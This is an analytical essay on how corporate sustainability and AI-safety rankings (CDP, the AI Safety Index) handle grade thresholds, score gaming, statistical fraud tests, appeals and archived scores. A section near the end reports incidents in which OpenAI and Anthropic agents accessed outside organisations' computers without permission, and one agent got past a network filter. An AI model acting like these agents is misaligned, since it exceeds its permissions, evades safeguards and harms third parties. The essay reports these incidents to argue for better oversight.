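OpenAI isn't the only close case. In the Future of Life Institute's published scores for July, five of the nine companies were within 0.05 of a threshold.

| Company | Score | Grade | Nearest threshold | Chance that the true score is on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | 2.70 for a B- | 34% |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | 2.30 for a C+ | 42% |
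| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | 2.00 for a C | 46% |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | 1.30 for a D+ | 42% |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | 0.70 for a D- | 31% |

If the errors were independent, the chance that all five companies got the letter grade matching their true score would be only about 8%. A lower standard error would make the grades more reliable, but even at 0.05, there would be a 34% chance that OpenAI's true score belonged in the C+ band.

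The change between editions is even less certain than the grade, because both scores contain errors. If those errors were independent, the difference would have a standard error of about 0.14, and the chance that OpenAI's true score had fallen at all would be about 58%. The comparison may be somewhat more reliable than that, because most reviewers served on both panels and some of their individual leniency or strictness probably cancels out. It still doesn't support a headline about OpenAI becoming less safe.

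### Making thresholds matter less

The simplest remedy is to publish the score beside the letter, as the institute does. Readers can then see that OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02, although a downward arrow in the results table still draws attention to the lower grade. Publishing scores also gives companies a reason again to inflate their answers slightly within a band. It could discourage weak companies from responding to CDP, for the reason Harbaugh and Rasmusen give. CDP could avoid this by publishing exact percentages only for companies in the A range, which have less reason to hide them.

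The institute could also calculate the standard error from the confidential grades and publish it without revealing who gave which grade. It could then print both letters, such as "C/C+", when a threshold lies within one standard error of a company's score. With a standard error of 0.1, all five companies in the table would get a double grade. Double grades create new thresholds, at 2.2 and 2.4 in OpenAI's case, but crossing one would change the grade by only half a step.

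A ranking could also change a company's grade only when its score crosses the threshold by a margin. With a margin of 0.1, OpenAI would have lost its C+ only if its score had fallen below 2.20. Of the eight companies in both editions, five changed grade between December and July. With this margin, OpenAI would have kept its C+ and Meta its D, while xAI would have dropped to a D- instead of an F. Z.ai and DeepSeek would still have fallen to the grades they received.

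A margin prevents many accidental changes. If a company's true score is exactly at the threshold and the standard error is 0.1, it has a 50% chance of losing its grade in the next edition without a margin and a 16% chance with one. But a margin can also delay upgrades for companies that have really improved. Meta's score rose from 1.10 to 1.32, which has about a 94% chance of being a true improvement under the same assumptions, yet its grade would have stayed the same. Companies with the same score can also get different grades, since a newcomer with 2.28 would get a C while OpenAI kept a C+. A margin is therefore more useful when readers care about changes in a company's grade than when they mainly compare companies.

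A gate can stop a company from crossing a threshold with easily inflated points if outsiders can check whether the company passes it, but each gate also adds another threshold.

A ranker could also set the thresholds after companies submit their answers. In the example with 20-point bands, suppose it picks each threshold at random from the eight-point range around its usual position. Each point a company adds between 76 and 84 then raises its chance of the higher grade by one eighth, which is worth €2,500. Previously, a single point could be worth €20,000. The largest inflation falls from 6.3 points to 2.5, and the average cost per company falls from about €2,100 to €1,200. However, the share of companies that inflate their scores rises from 32% to 46%, and average inflation is still one point.

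CDP's right to adjust its thresholds before release has a similar effect, since no company can be certain that 80% will be enough. But CDP decides after seeing the responses, so critics could suspect it of choosing a threshold that helps a client or produces a convenient number of A grades. Setting the threshold by a public lottery, or by a formula announced before the deadline, would avoid this.

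Finally, a ranker could award grades by quota, such as an A for the best 5%. Companies couldn't know the threshold in advance, and if they all inflated their answers, the number of A grades wouldn't rise. But it wouldn't rise if they all improved either, so the quota would hide progress. Companies would also have a reason to keep good practices from their rivals.

A quota makes each grade depend on who else takes part. With 20,000 companies, a 5% quota gives 1,000 A grades, but with 17,000 it gives 850. If the 3,000 companies that left were all weak, 150 companies could lose their A without getting any worse. A quota is therefore a poor way to tell a buyer whether a supplier meets a standard, though it makes sense for a prize with a fixed number of winners.

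### Why the A List has grown

The number of A grades at CDP has risen quickly. CDP Turkey (2021) counted 200 companies on that year's climate A List, fewer than the year before, a drop that BusinessGreen (2021) attributed to higher expectations. CDP (2026) later reported that climate A grades had risen from 346 in 2023 to 751 in 2025. The table adds the 2024 figures from CSR Egypt. It also adds the December 2026 results, for which Sustainability Online gives the share of companies with an A in each theme.

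| Year | Climate | Water | Forests | Companies with at least one A | Share of companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 200 | 118 | 24 | Fewer than 300 | 2% |
| 2023 | 346 | 101 | 30 | | |
| 2024 | 462 | 133 | 26 | 515 | 2% |
| 2025 | 751 | 263 | 55 | 877, later 899 | 4%, later 5% |
| 2026 | 5% of companies | 2% | 0.3% | 1,032 | 6% |

The other figures give an estimate of the number of climate A grades in 2026. Of the 1,032 companies, 244 had two A grades and 39 had three, for a total of 1,354 A grades. Subtracting the A grades for water (about 2% of the companies scored) and forests (0.3%) leaves between 800 and 1,000 for climate. The number of climate A grades therefore probably rose again, but much more slowly than in 2025.

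Even simple comparisons between years need care. CDP first reported 877 companies for 2025, but its website later showed 899. Successful appeals probably explain at least part of the difference, since CDP leaves companies off the public list while they appeal. The first count for 2026, 1,032, could rise in the same way. It is 18% higher than the first count for 2025 and 15% higher than the later one.

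The percentages depend on which companies CDP includes in the total. Almost 11,000 of the 22,100 companies that disclosed in 2025 used the questionnaire for small and medium-sized firms, which didn't offer an A that year. The 899 companies on the list were about 8% of the roughly 11,000 that filled in the full questionnaire. If many more small firms began disclosing to CDP, the share of all disclosing companies with an A would fall even if every large company kept its grade.

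The biggest jump came in 2025, when the A List grew by more than 70%, according to ESG Today's *CDP Reports 70% Jump in Companies Awarded Top Sustainability Reporting Scores*. Higher participation can't explain this growth. If the 515 companies on the 2024 list were about 2% of those scored, CDP must have scored at least 20,600 that year, compared with nearly 20,000 in 2025.

Looser written rules don't seem to be the main explanation either. CDP (2025) described the changes to that year's questionnaire as minimal and its scoring methodology as stable, with clearer wording. But clearer wording can make points easier to earn, and CDP could have adjusted the thresholds during scoring. CDP's *Legacy Disclosure and Scoring Materials* includes a document on the changes to the 2025 scoring methodology and essential criteria, which a researcher could check question by question.

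Companies may also have become better at filling in the form. In 2024, CDP combined its separate questionnaires on climate, forests and water into one and extended its essential criteria. A company that missed one criterion that year could learn from its result and fix the answer in 2025. Because missing one criterion can keep a company from a higher grade, many small corrections could produce many new A grades. This can't fully explain the increase, since climate A grades also rose by about a third in 2024, when the form was new.

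CDP attributed the growth since 2023 to companies' increasing recognition that climate and nature are connected. Some companies have surely improved their practices too. But the count of A grades would also have risen if companies had improved only their answers, which Callery's earlier findings on strategic disclosure would lead us to expect.

CDP changed its scoring rules again in 2026. KPMG notes that CDP simplified its scoring of low-carbon and renewable energy and changed some climate scoring to encourage companies to report how they are adapting to climate change. CDP also began to count rubber, cocoa and coffee in its forests scores. A chocolate maker's forests grade could therefore change even if the company kept buying the same beans from the same farms.

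### Scoring one year under two sets of rules

A ranker can separate easier grading from better answers by scoring the same answers under both the old and the new rules. Suppose 1,000 companies take part in two successive years, and the number of A grades rises from 50 to 100 after the ranker changes its rules. This table shows what the ranker might find by scoring both years' answers under both sets of rules.

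| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| First-year answers | 50 A grades | 75 A grades |
| Second-year answers | 70 A grades | 100 A grades |

Under the old rules, the second-year answers earn 20 more A grades than the first-year answers, so this comparison attributes 20 of the 50 extra A grades to better answers and 30 to easier rules. If the ranker instead starts by applying the new rules to the first-year answers, the easier rules add 25 A grades and better answers add the other 25. The results differ because the new rules help the second-year answers more. Averaging the two results attributes 22.5 of the extra A grades to better answers and 27.5 to easier rules.

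A ranker often can't fill in the whole table, because nobody answered the new questions in the first year. It can usually score the second-year answers under the old rules if it keeps the old questions on the form. Those scores may be slightly too low, since companies wrote their answers with the new rules in mind. The ranker should compare only companies that took part in both years, so that newcomers and departures don't affect the comparison.

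A company may give better answers without changing its practices. To find out whether practices improved, the ranker has to check a sample of the new A grades against evidence such as fuel bills. If 20 companies earned an A through better answers and an audit found real improvements at only 12, the other eight would have either learned to describe what they were already doing or inflated their answers.

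To do this, CDP could start by rescoring only the companies that got a B or better, since few others are likely to reach an A under either set of rules. Software already does most of the scoring, which would limit the extra work. Each year, CDP could then publish the number of A grades under the current rules and the number under last year's. Journalists could use the count under last year's rules to report growth without mistaking a change in the rules for progress.

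Scores in the AI Safety Index fell instead. The eight companies graded in both recent editions averaged 1.56 in December and 1.39 in July. In Risk Assessment, where the six indicators stayed the same, six of the eight companies got a lower letter grade and only Meta got a higher one. The companies may have tested their newer models less thoroughly, or the reviewers may have become stricter as the models became more dangerous.

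The institute uses expert judgment instead of fixed rules, so it can't rescore the evidence with a formula. It could calculate July's averages using only the six reviewers who served on both panels, to remove the effect of the change in membership. It could also ask July's reviewers to regrade a few of the December evidence sheets. For example, OpenAI's Risk Assessment grade fell from a B in December to a C+ in July. If July's reviewers also gave the December sheet a C+, the reviewers had probably become stricter, but if they gave it a B, the newer evidence was probably weaker.

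## Testing a ranking for gaming and correcting it

Scoring the same answers under old and new rules shows whether grading has become easier, but not whether the answers are honest. A ranker with thousands of responses can also search them for signs of gaming. This is usually much cheaper than auditing, but every such sign also has innocent explanations.

### Thresholds, digits and sums

The simplest sign to look for is bunching at a threshold. Suppose about 40 companies normally get each percentage score around CDP's 80% threshold, but 70 get exactly 80%. Chance would usually move the count by about six (the square root of 40), so an excess of 30 is almost certainly not chance. The excess suggests that companies aimed at the threshold or that scorers rounded up borderline answers, but it doesn't show which 30 companies were involved or that they did anything dishonest.

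People who make up numbers tend to start too many of them with high digits. In many sets of figures that range from tiny to huge, the share that begin with the digit d is log₁₀(1 + 1/d), a pattern called Benford's law. About 30% begin with a 1 and fewer than 5% with a 9. Myllymaki, Pham and Sihvonen (2026), in *Global variation in GHG emissions disclosure quality*, used Benford's law and two other techniques to look for irregularities in companies' reported emissions across 42 countries.

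The law is better suited to comparing large groups like these than to judging one company. If a pump manufacturer reports 100 figures, about 30 should begin with a 1, but anything from 21 to 39 would be unremarkable. The test also misses an important kind of cheating. A company could understate every figure by 20% and pass, because figures that follow Benford's law still follow it after they are all multiplied by the same number.

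Garcia-Vega, Hoepner and colleagues (2023) ran a simpler test on the reports that oil and gas companies sent to CDP between 2010 and 2019. They checked whether each breakdown of a company's emissions added up to the total, and in 38.9% of cases it did not. A mismatch means that at least one figure is wrong or missing, but not necessarily that anyone lied. When figures don't add up, it would be better for CDP to accept them, record the mismatch and ask the company to explain it. If the form rejected them instead, a careless company might just change a number until the form accepted it.

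Software can also compare the wording of answers by counting the five-word sequences they share. If two answers contain 140 different sequences in total and 60 appear in both, the overlap is 43%. Two pump manufacturers could honestly share that much text if they used the same consultant. The overlap is more suspicious when the shared text includes something that should be unique to one company, such as a repair on a particular date. Low overlap doesn't show that the answers were written independently, since a chatbot can reword a paragraph in seconds.

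### Mistakes that favour the company

Careless mistakes should lower a company's score about as often as they raise it. If 100 companies give inconsistent answers and the inconsistency helps 80 of them, carelessness alone is a poor explanation. Even then, some of the 80 may not have lied, because a company may recheck the answers that lowered its score but not the ones that wrongly raised it.

In *Unmasking Strategic Disclosure*, Callery and Perkins (2017) used several statistical methods to look for strategic disclosure in companies' responses to CDP. They concluded that companies tended to give misleading accounts of their performance to maximise their scores, without substantially improving that performance. Their 2021 article, *Detecting False Accounts in Intermediated Voluntary Disclosure*, returned to the subject. Callery's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Information and Incentives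 in Voluntary Corporate Provision of Public Goods*, examined detailed data from a large emissions disclosure programme. It found widespread inconsistencies, which suggested that companies were systematically trying to mislead readers about how well they managed carbon. Such a pattern across many companies can reveal a motive, but it doesn't prove what any one of them intended.

A ranker can also check a claim against the same company's figures from other years. In *Research focus*, Callery describes a study with Eun-Hee Kim that followed companies' emissions targets from year to year. Companies often said they had met a target when their own disclosed emissions implied otherwise. They also regularly changed the terms of their targets, which became less ambitious over time. CDP already holds the data for this check, so it could calculate progress itself instead of asking companies whether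 they are on track.

Some targets disappear before the company reports a result. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023) found 1,041 companies in CDP's data with targets that ended in 2020. Of these, 88 missed their targets, and another 320 had targets that disappeared. The reported failure rate is 8%, but if every target that disappeared was missed, the true rate was 39%. The media covered only three of the 88 failures, so companies had little to fear from admitting a failure and even less from saying nothing. A ranking should keep each target on the form until its end date and make the company report the result.

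### Lower totals without lower emissions

Outside records allow a stronger test. Suppose pump manufacturers' scores for energy management rise by 12 points in three years when based on their own accounts, but by only three when based on their electricity bills. The gap could be due to gaming, but good management may also take a few years to lower the bills. The ranker should therefore check whether the gap later closes, as it would if the improvement were real. The study of Californian nursing homes used patients' complaints in a similar way.

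Self-reported improvements can also be true but unrepresentative. *Strategic Environmental Disclosure*, a study of a voluntary US government registry for greenhouse gases, found that selective disclosure let companies report reductions while their emissions rose. Companies that stayed out of the registry cut their emissions more. A ranking based only on reported reductions would have put the companies in the wrong order.

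The timing of a change can also point to gaming. Gipper, Sampson and Shi studied 896 listed companies between 2012 and 2021, some of which had faced a severe, widely reported controversy about pollution. Companies were more likely to underreport their emissions in the four years after such a controversy, according to UW Foster School of Business' *After Climate Scandals, Some Companies Don’t Fix Emissions—They Fix the Numbers*. Testing for this requires an estimate of what the company should have reported, because an embarrassed company may report a lower figure after really cutting its emissions.

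Companies can lower their reported emissions without inventing data. They usually calculate emissions by multiplying an activity, such as burning a litre of diesel, by a standard factor, and they can choose among several approved sets of factors. King's College London's *New research shows how companies could be gaming their reported greenhouse gas emissions* reports that the least flattering choice of data and method could produce a total 4.6 to 6.7 times as large as the most flattering one. If that range applied to a pump manufacturer that emitted 20,000 tonnes by the least flattering method, the company could report as little as 3,000 tonnes. That figure would still pass checks for arithmetic errors and unusual digit patterns. A ranker can prevent this by collecting the litres of fuel and kilowatt-hours of electricity each company used and applying the same set of factors to all of them.

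### Whether good scores predict good results

All these tests are ways to find faults in the answers. A ranker can instead check whether companies with better scores later behave better. In *How Well Do Social Ratings Actually Measure Corporate Social Responsibility?* (2009), Aaron Chatterji, David Levine and Michael Toffel did this for the ratings of KLD, a research firm. KLD listed each company's environmental strengths and concerns separately, so the researchers could test each list against later pollution and breaches of environmental rules.

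KLD's concerns summarized a company's past record fairly well. Companies with more concerns also went on to pollute slightly more and break more rules, but the strengths didn't predict either outcome. The researchers also found that KLD could have predicted more from the same public data with a better formula.

The difference may exist because concerns often came from fines and emissions data, while strengths included things like recycling programmes, which companies have good reason to advertise. The study doesn't prove this explanation, but it shows why a ranker should test each part of a score separately. A total that combines a useful list with a useless one may still predict something, so a ranker who tests only the total wouldn't notice that half of it could be removed.

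Callery's 2026 study was the same kind of test, and it found no average link between higher CDP ratings and better carbon performance. Gaming could explain such a result, but so could indicators that measure the wrong things, or an outcome that depends mostly on how many orders a factory gets. A rating can also fail the test because companies respond to it. If a bad grade embarrasses a company into cutting its pollution, as seems to have happened with KLD's ratings, the grade will look like a poor prediction a few years later.

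A score that predicts violations may only be repeating companies' past records, because companies that polluted last year tend to pollute again this year. To check, the ranker should first predict violations from each company's past record alone, then add the score and see whether the prediction improves.

### What to do with a suspicious result

The ranker should audit a company with a suspicious result before lowering its grade. Suppose 5% of 20,000 companies give false answers, and a test flags 30% of those companies and 1% of the honest ones. The test will flag 300 dishonest companies and 190 honest ones. If the ranker downgraded every flagged company, nearly two in five of them would be honest.

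Flagging only the companies that fail two independent tests would produce a list of about 90 dishonest companies and two honest ones. That list is much more reliable, but it misses about 910 of the 1,000 companies that gave false answers. In practice, two tests are rarely independent. A company with a chaotic accounts department will probably fail both the sums and the comparison with last year.

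The ranker should therefore announce that it runs such tests but not publish exactly what triggers a flag. It can publish the method a few years later, after adopting a new one, so that outsiders can check whether it treated companies fairly.

### Why nine companies need a different method

None of these statistical tests works well on the AI Safety Index. With nine companies, a bunch above a threshold might be only two companies. The rank correlation between the grades and some later outcome, which measures how closely the two orderings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, would have to reach about 0.7 before chance became an unlikely explanation. The outcomes are also few and hard to compare, since one company may have hundreds of times as many users as another.

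When a ranking covers only a few companies, someone can check every claim by hand. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* for the 16 companies that made eight commitments to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the wording of the original text, for a total of 480 decisions. For each decision, they looked for evidence published by the company by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored everything separately and had to give a source and a quotation for each score.

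OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The average was 53%. Several companies had published accounts of how they had kept their promises, and the researchers rejected some of the claims. Meta said it had met the commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models. The researchers gave no credit for this because they counted only information shared with other companies or governments beyond what was already public. Salesforce pointed to its bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws, but didn't say that the programme covered its AI systems.

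The method was sometimes too generous. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full credit for marking AI-generated images and sound, although only eight make models that produce them. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even when they did something else that undercut it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, even though Wang and colleagues note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

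The study also used only what the companies had disclosed, leaving out leaks and news reports. This is fair in that each company controls its own evidence, but it means the study can detect only unsupported claims, not well-documented lies. A score of zero also doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, since most of the commitments didn't require it to publish anything.

Even yes-or-no questions left room for judgement. The two scorers agreed on 363 of the 480 decisions (75.6%), which is only about halfway between perfect agreement and the roughly 50% expected if both had answered yes at random 53% of the time. The whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. That is about seven decisions per company, each worth 3.3 points, so roughly 24 points of an average company's score depended on discussion. The researchers blame much of the disagreement on the vague wording of the commitments.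 Publishing the first-round disagreements beside each score would show readers which results are firm.

### Second panels and other scorecards

The AI Safety Index relies on judgement far more than the White House study does, so checking its grades with a second set of reviewers would be more useful. The Future of Life Institute could give the same evidence to another seven reviewers and compare the two sets of grades. Although there are only nine companies, each has six domain grades, so there would be 54 comparisons.

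The pattern of differences between the two panels' grades would matter more than the average difference. If the second panel graded every company 0.3 points lower, it would be stricter, but the ranking would not change. If it graded eight companies the same and Meta much lower, someone should reread the evidence on Meta. Comparing the panels would not reveal a false claim that both had believed.

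Someone other than the institute should choose the second panel. Including people who build open models would test Mistral's complaint to Axios that the index penalises such models, whose users can add their own safeguards. If this panel also gave Mistral an F, the complaint would be much weaker.

An easier check is to compare the ranking with another scorecard. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rates how well AI developers manage risk. In its July 2025 ratings, Anthropic came first, followed by OpenAI, Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI. The AI Safety Index's 2026 grades for safety frameworks put these companies in the same order, except that Google DeepMind was ahead of Meta. If the two orders were unrelated, they would agree this closely only about 4% of the time.

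That is weaker support than it seems. The Future of Life Institute divides this domain into the same four headings as SaferAI: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Both organisations read the same published frameworks, so a company with a well-written framework that its staff ignore could do well on both. The ratings are also a year apart, and companies revised their frameworks in between, so the disagreement over Meta and Google DeepMind may reflect a real change. Comparing scorecards is most useful for finding disagreements to investigate, especially when one uses evidence that the other doesn't.

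### Incidents after the evidence closed

Events can also test a grade. The institute stopped collecting evidence for its July 2026 index on 3 June. Over the next four months, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) had accessed outside computers without permission. The table shows three of these disclosures.

| Incident | When it happened | Who disclosed it first | Company's response |
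|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, on 16 July | Contained the agents and later paused some training for two weeks |
| Anthropic models breached three organisations | From April | Anthropic, on 30 July | Halted outside cyber evaluations and paused some riskier training for several weeks |
| An OpenAI agent got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot | 20 September | OpenAI, by 25 September | Stopped the training run and paused other work with its most capable models |

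The dates for the Hugging Face incident come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), and Axios reported the training pause that month in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anadolu Agency covered Anthropic's disclosure in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026), and Anthropic described its response a month later in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The Press Trust of India reported the September incident in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Reuters reported that Anthropic also disclosed a fourth incident in September.

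The incidents at Anthropic and OpenAI don't prove that their grades, the two best in the index, were wrong. A C+ didn't mean that a company would have no incidents. The reviewers also couldn't have known about these incidents, even though some of Anthropic's breaches began before the cutoff for evidence. And the companies with the most capable agents, which run the most demanding tests on them, have more chances for this kind of accident than a company like Mistral.

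The incidents would also have little effect on the overall grades. If the panel had lowered both companies by a full letter in Current Harms, the domain that includes safety incidents, each would have lost 0.17 points overall. Anthropic would have fallen from 2.66 to 2.49 and kept its C+, and OpenAI would have fallen from 2.28 to 2.11 and kept its C.

The incidents do expose a gap in the indicators. Anthropic's breaches and the Hugging Face attack happened while the companies were testing their models, and companies earn credit in the index for testing. None of its six Risk Assessment indicators covers whether a company safely isolates the models it tests, although the Existential Safety domain has one on internal monitoring and control. A developer can therefore get credit for a demanding test that endangers other people's computers. The next edition could cover what stops a model from leaving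 the test environment and who verified that it works.

### Why counting incidents can mislead

Suppose well-run AI developers have a 30% chance of a serious incident in a year and badly run ones have a 60% chance. If half of all developers are well run, an incident at a company lowers the chance that it is well run from 50% to 33%, so the incident is evidence that the company is badly run but far from proof.

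The public usually sees only the incidents that someone finds and discloses. If well-run companies find and disclose 90% of their incidents and badly run ones only 30%, the chance of a disclosed incident is 27% at a well-run company and 18% at a badly run one. A disclosed incident then raises the chance that the company is well run to 60%. A ranking that took points off for every disclosure would penalize well-run companies more often than badly run ones and give all of them a reason to stop looking for incidents.

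With other numbers the result could reverse, so a ranker can't assume that disclosed incidents are a good sign either. But it should separate the incidents that companies disclose themselves from those that victims, journalists or regulators find first, because whether the second kind becomes public depends much less on how open the company is. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible, so the public didn't hear of it because of OpenAI's openness.

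### Scoring the disclosure instead

A better indicator would score how quickly and how fully a company discloses an incident. To score speed, a ranker would measure both the time from the incident to its discovery and the time from discovery to publication. If the ranker measured only the time from discovery, a company could look fast by discovering incidents late. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI took nine days from the start of the attack to identify its own agents. At Anthropic, at least three months passed between the earliest breach and the announcement, but the dates in the table don't show how much of that time passed before the company knew.

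To score how complete a company's account of an incident is, the ranker could give a point for each of five facts: what the system did, whom it affected, how the company found out, what the company has changed since, and whether an outsider checked the account. The Hugging Face case would earn the last point, because METR published its own investigation on 26 August. The ranker should show the incident's severity beside these points and not let one offset the other, because prompt disclosure of a break-in helps other companies protect themselves but doesn't undo it.

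The obvious weakness is that a company that finds no incidents has no disclosures to time. Giving it full marks would reward companies for failing to notice incidents, but giving it zero would penalize a careful company that had none that year. The ranker could instead ask for evidence that the company would notice an incident. With the company's permission, an outside tester could stage a harmless escape without telling the security team and time how long the team takes to spot it.

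Companies could also bury a serious incident among dozens of trivial ones, so the indicator should score only incidents above a stated level of harm. Publishing an incident before the vulnerability is fixed can help attackers, so a company should be able to notify the affected organisation and the authorities first. The ranker should count the date of that notice if a public account follows within a fixed period.

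### Appeals and the mistakes nobody reports

New evidence sometimes shows that the ranker made a mistake. A company that disagrees with its CDP score can submit an appeal form, which CDP's scoring oversight team reviews. CDP may re-examine the company's whole response, including answers the company didn't mention in its appeal, and CDP's decision is final.

The right to re-examine a company's whole response discourages appeals that are unlikely to succeed. If a higher grade is worth €40,000 and an appeal costs €1,000 in staff time, a company whose grade can't fall should appeal whenever it has more than a 2.5% chance of winning. If the review can also lower its grade, a company that knows some of its other answers are weak will be more careful. But this risk may also stop a company from reporting an obvious scoring error. CDP could correct simple errors, such as a misread number, without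 reviewing the rest of the response.

The reviewers work for the organisation that gave the score, so they may be slow to admit a mistake. Having an outside reviewer hear a second and final appeal would help, at least when a single judgement decides the grade. Publishing how many appeals succeed on each question would also help, because a high success rate would show that the question's wording needs work.

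CDP leaves companies off its public list while they appeal, so a company with an embarrassing downgrade could appeal just to stay out of the news during the week when journalists write about the results. CDP could remove this incentive by publishing the disputed grade marked "under appeal".

Appeals also correct mistakes in only one direction, because companies don't appeal against grades that are too high. Suppose scorers grade 20 companies too low and another 20 too high. If appeals fix 15 of the low grades, five companies are still graded too low and 20 too high. The ranking as a whole is therefore a little too generous after every round of appeals.

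Rankers therefore need a way for others to challenge a score. A former employee of the pump manufacturer might know that its fourth factory is missing from the response. Challengers should have to identify a particular answer and provide evidence against it, and the company should be able to reply before the score changes. Otherwise rivals could use challenges to harass each other. At CDP the bigger obstacle is that few outsiders can read the responses, so most wouldn't know which answer to challenge.

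### Amendments, downgrades and archives

When a score changes between editions, the ranker should keep the old one visible and add a dated note. For example, the ranker could add to Anthropic's July entry that the grade used evidence up to 3 June and that on 30 July the company disclosed breaches dating back to April. Readers could then see that the breaches fell within the period the grade covered and that the reviewers learned of them later.

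Before lowering the grade, the institute should ask all nine companies whether anything similar happened to them. A downgrade based only on what one company volunteered would punish it for disclosing the problem. A ranker should also state in advance what can trigger a downgrade. It is sensible to downgrade a company if a scored answer is proved false or if an auditor withdraws an opinion that helped the company pass a gate, but not because of a week of bad press.

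The White House study shows how confusing a score can be without such notes. Its abstract gives an average of 17% for protecting model weights, while its results section gives 22.9%. Palantir's score accounts for the entire difference. The text lists Palantir among 11 companies with no points for this commitment, but the results table gives it all three points. Someone apparently revised the score and missed a few passages. A dated note would have shown readers whether ten or eleven companies scored zero.

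Changes to old scores can do more damage when nobody announces them. In *Is History Repeating Itself?* (2021), Florian Berg, Kornelia Fabisik and Zacharias Sautner compared earlier and later downloads of Refinitiv's past ESG scores and found that many had changed. An investor who relied on the later download would have believed that companies with higher scores had done better on the stock market, but the original scores showed no such link. The researchers also found that the rewriting was continuing.

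Refinitiv may have had good reasons for some of the changes, such as better data or an improved method. But a test of whether scores predict results has to use the scores that existed before the results were known. Scores revised later may reflect those results, which can make a rating with no predictive value seem to predict them.

An archive needs each year's rules as well as the scores, because without the old rules a later reader would mistake a change in method for a change in a company's performance. IÉSEG's *ESG performance*, an article from a French business school, describes a rating that subtracted the number of a company's weaknesses from the number of its strengths. A company with 20 strengths and 10 weaknesses had a rating of 10 in 2009. If the agency then decided that only 15 of the strengths were relevant to the company's industry, the rating fell to 5 in 2010, although the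 company had not changed. The new method affected nearly 80% of the companies studied, and the scores of about 60% of those fell.

For rankings that rely on judgement, the archive should also keep the evidence exactly as the reviewers saw it, because web pages change and companies take down policies they have dropped. The appendices to each edition of the AI Safety Index already preserve much of this material, so a new panel could regrade the July 2026 edition years from now.
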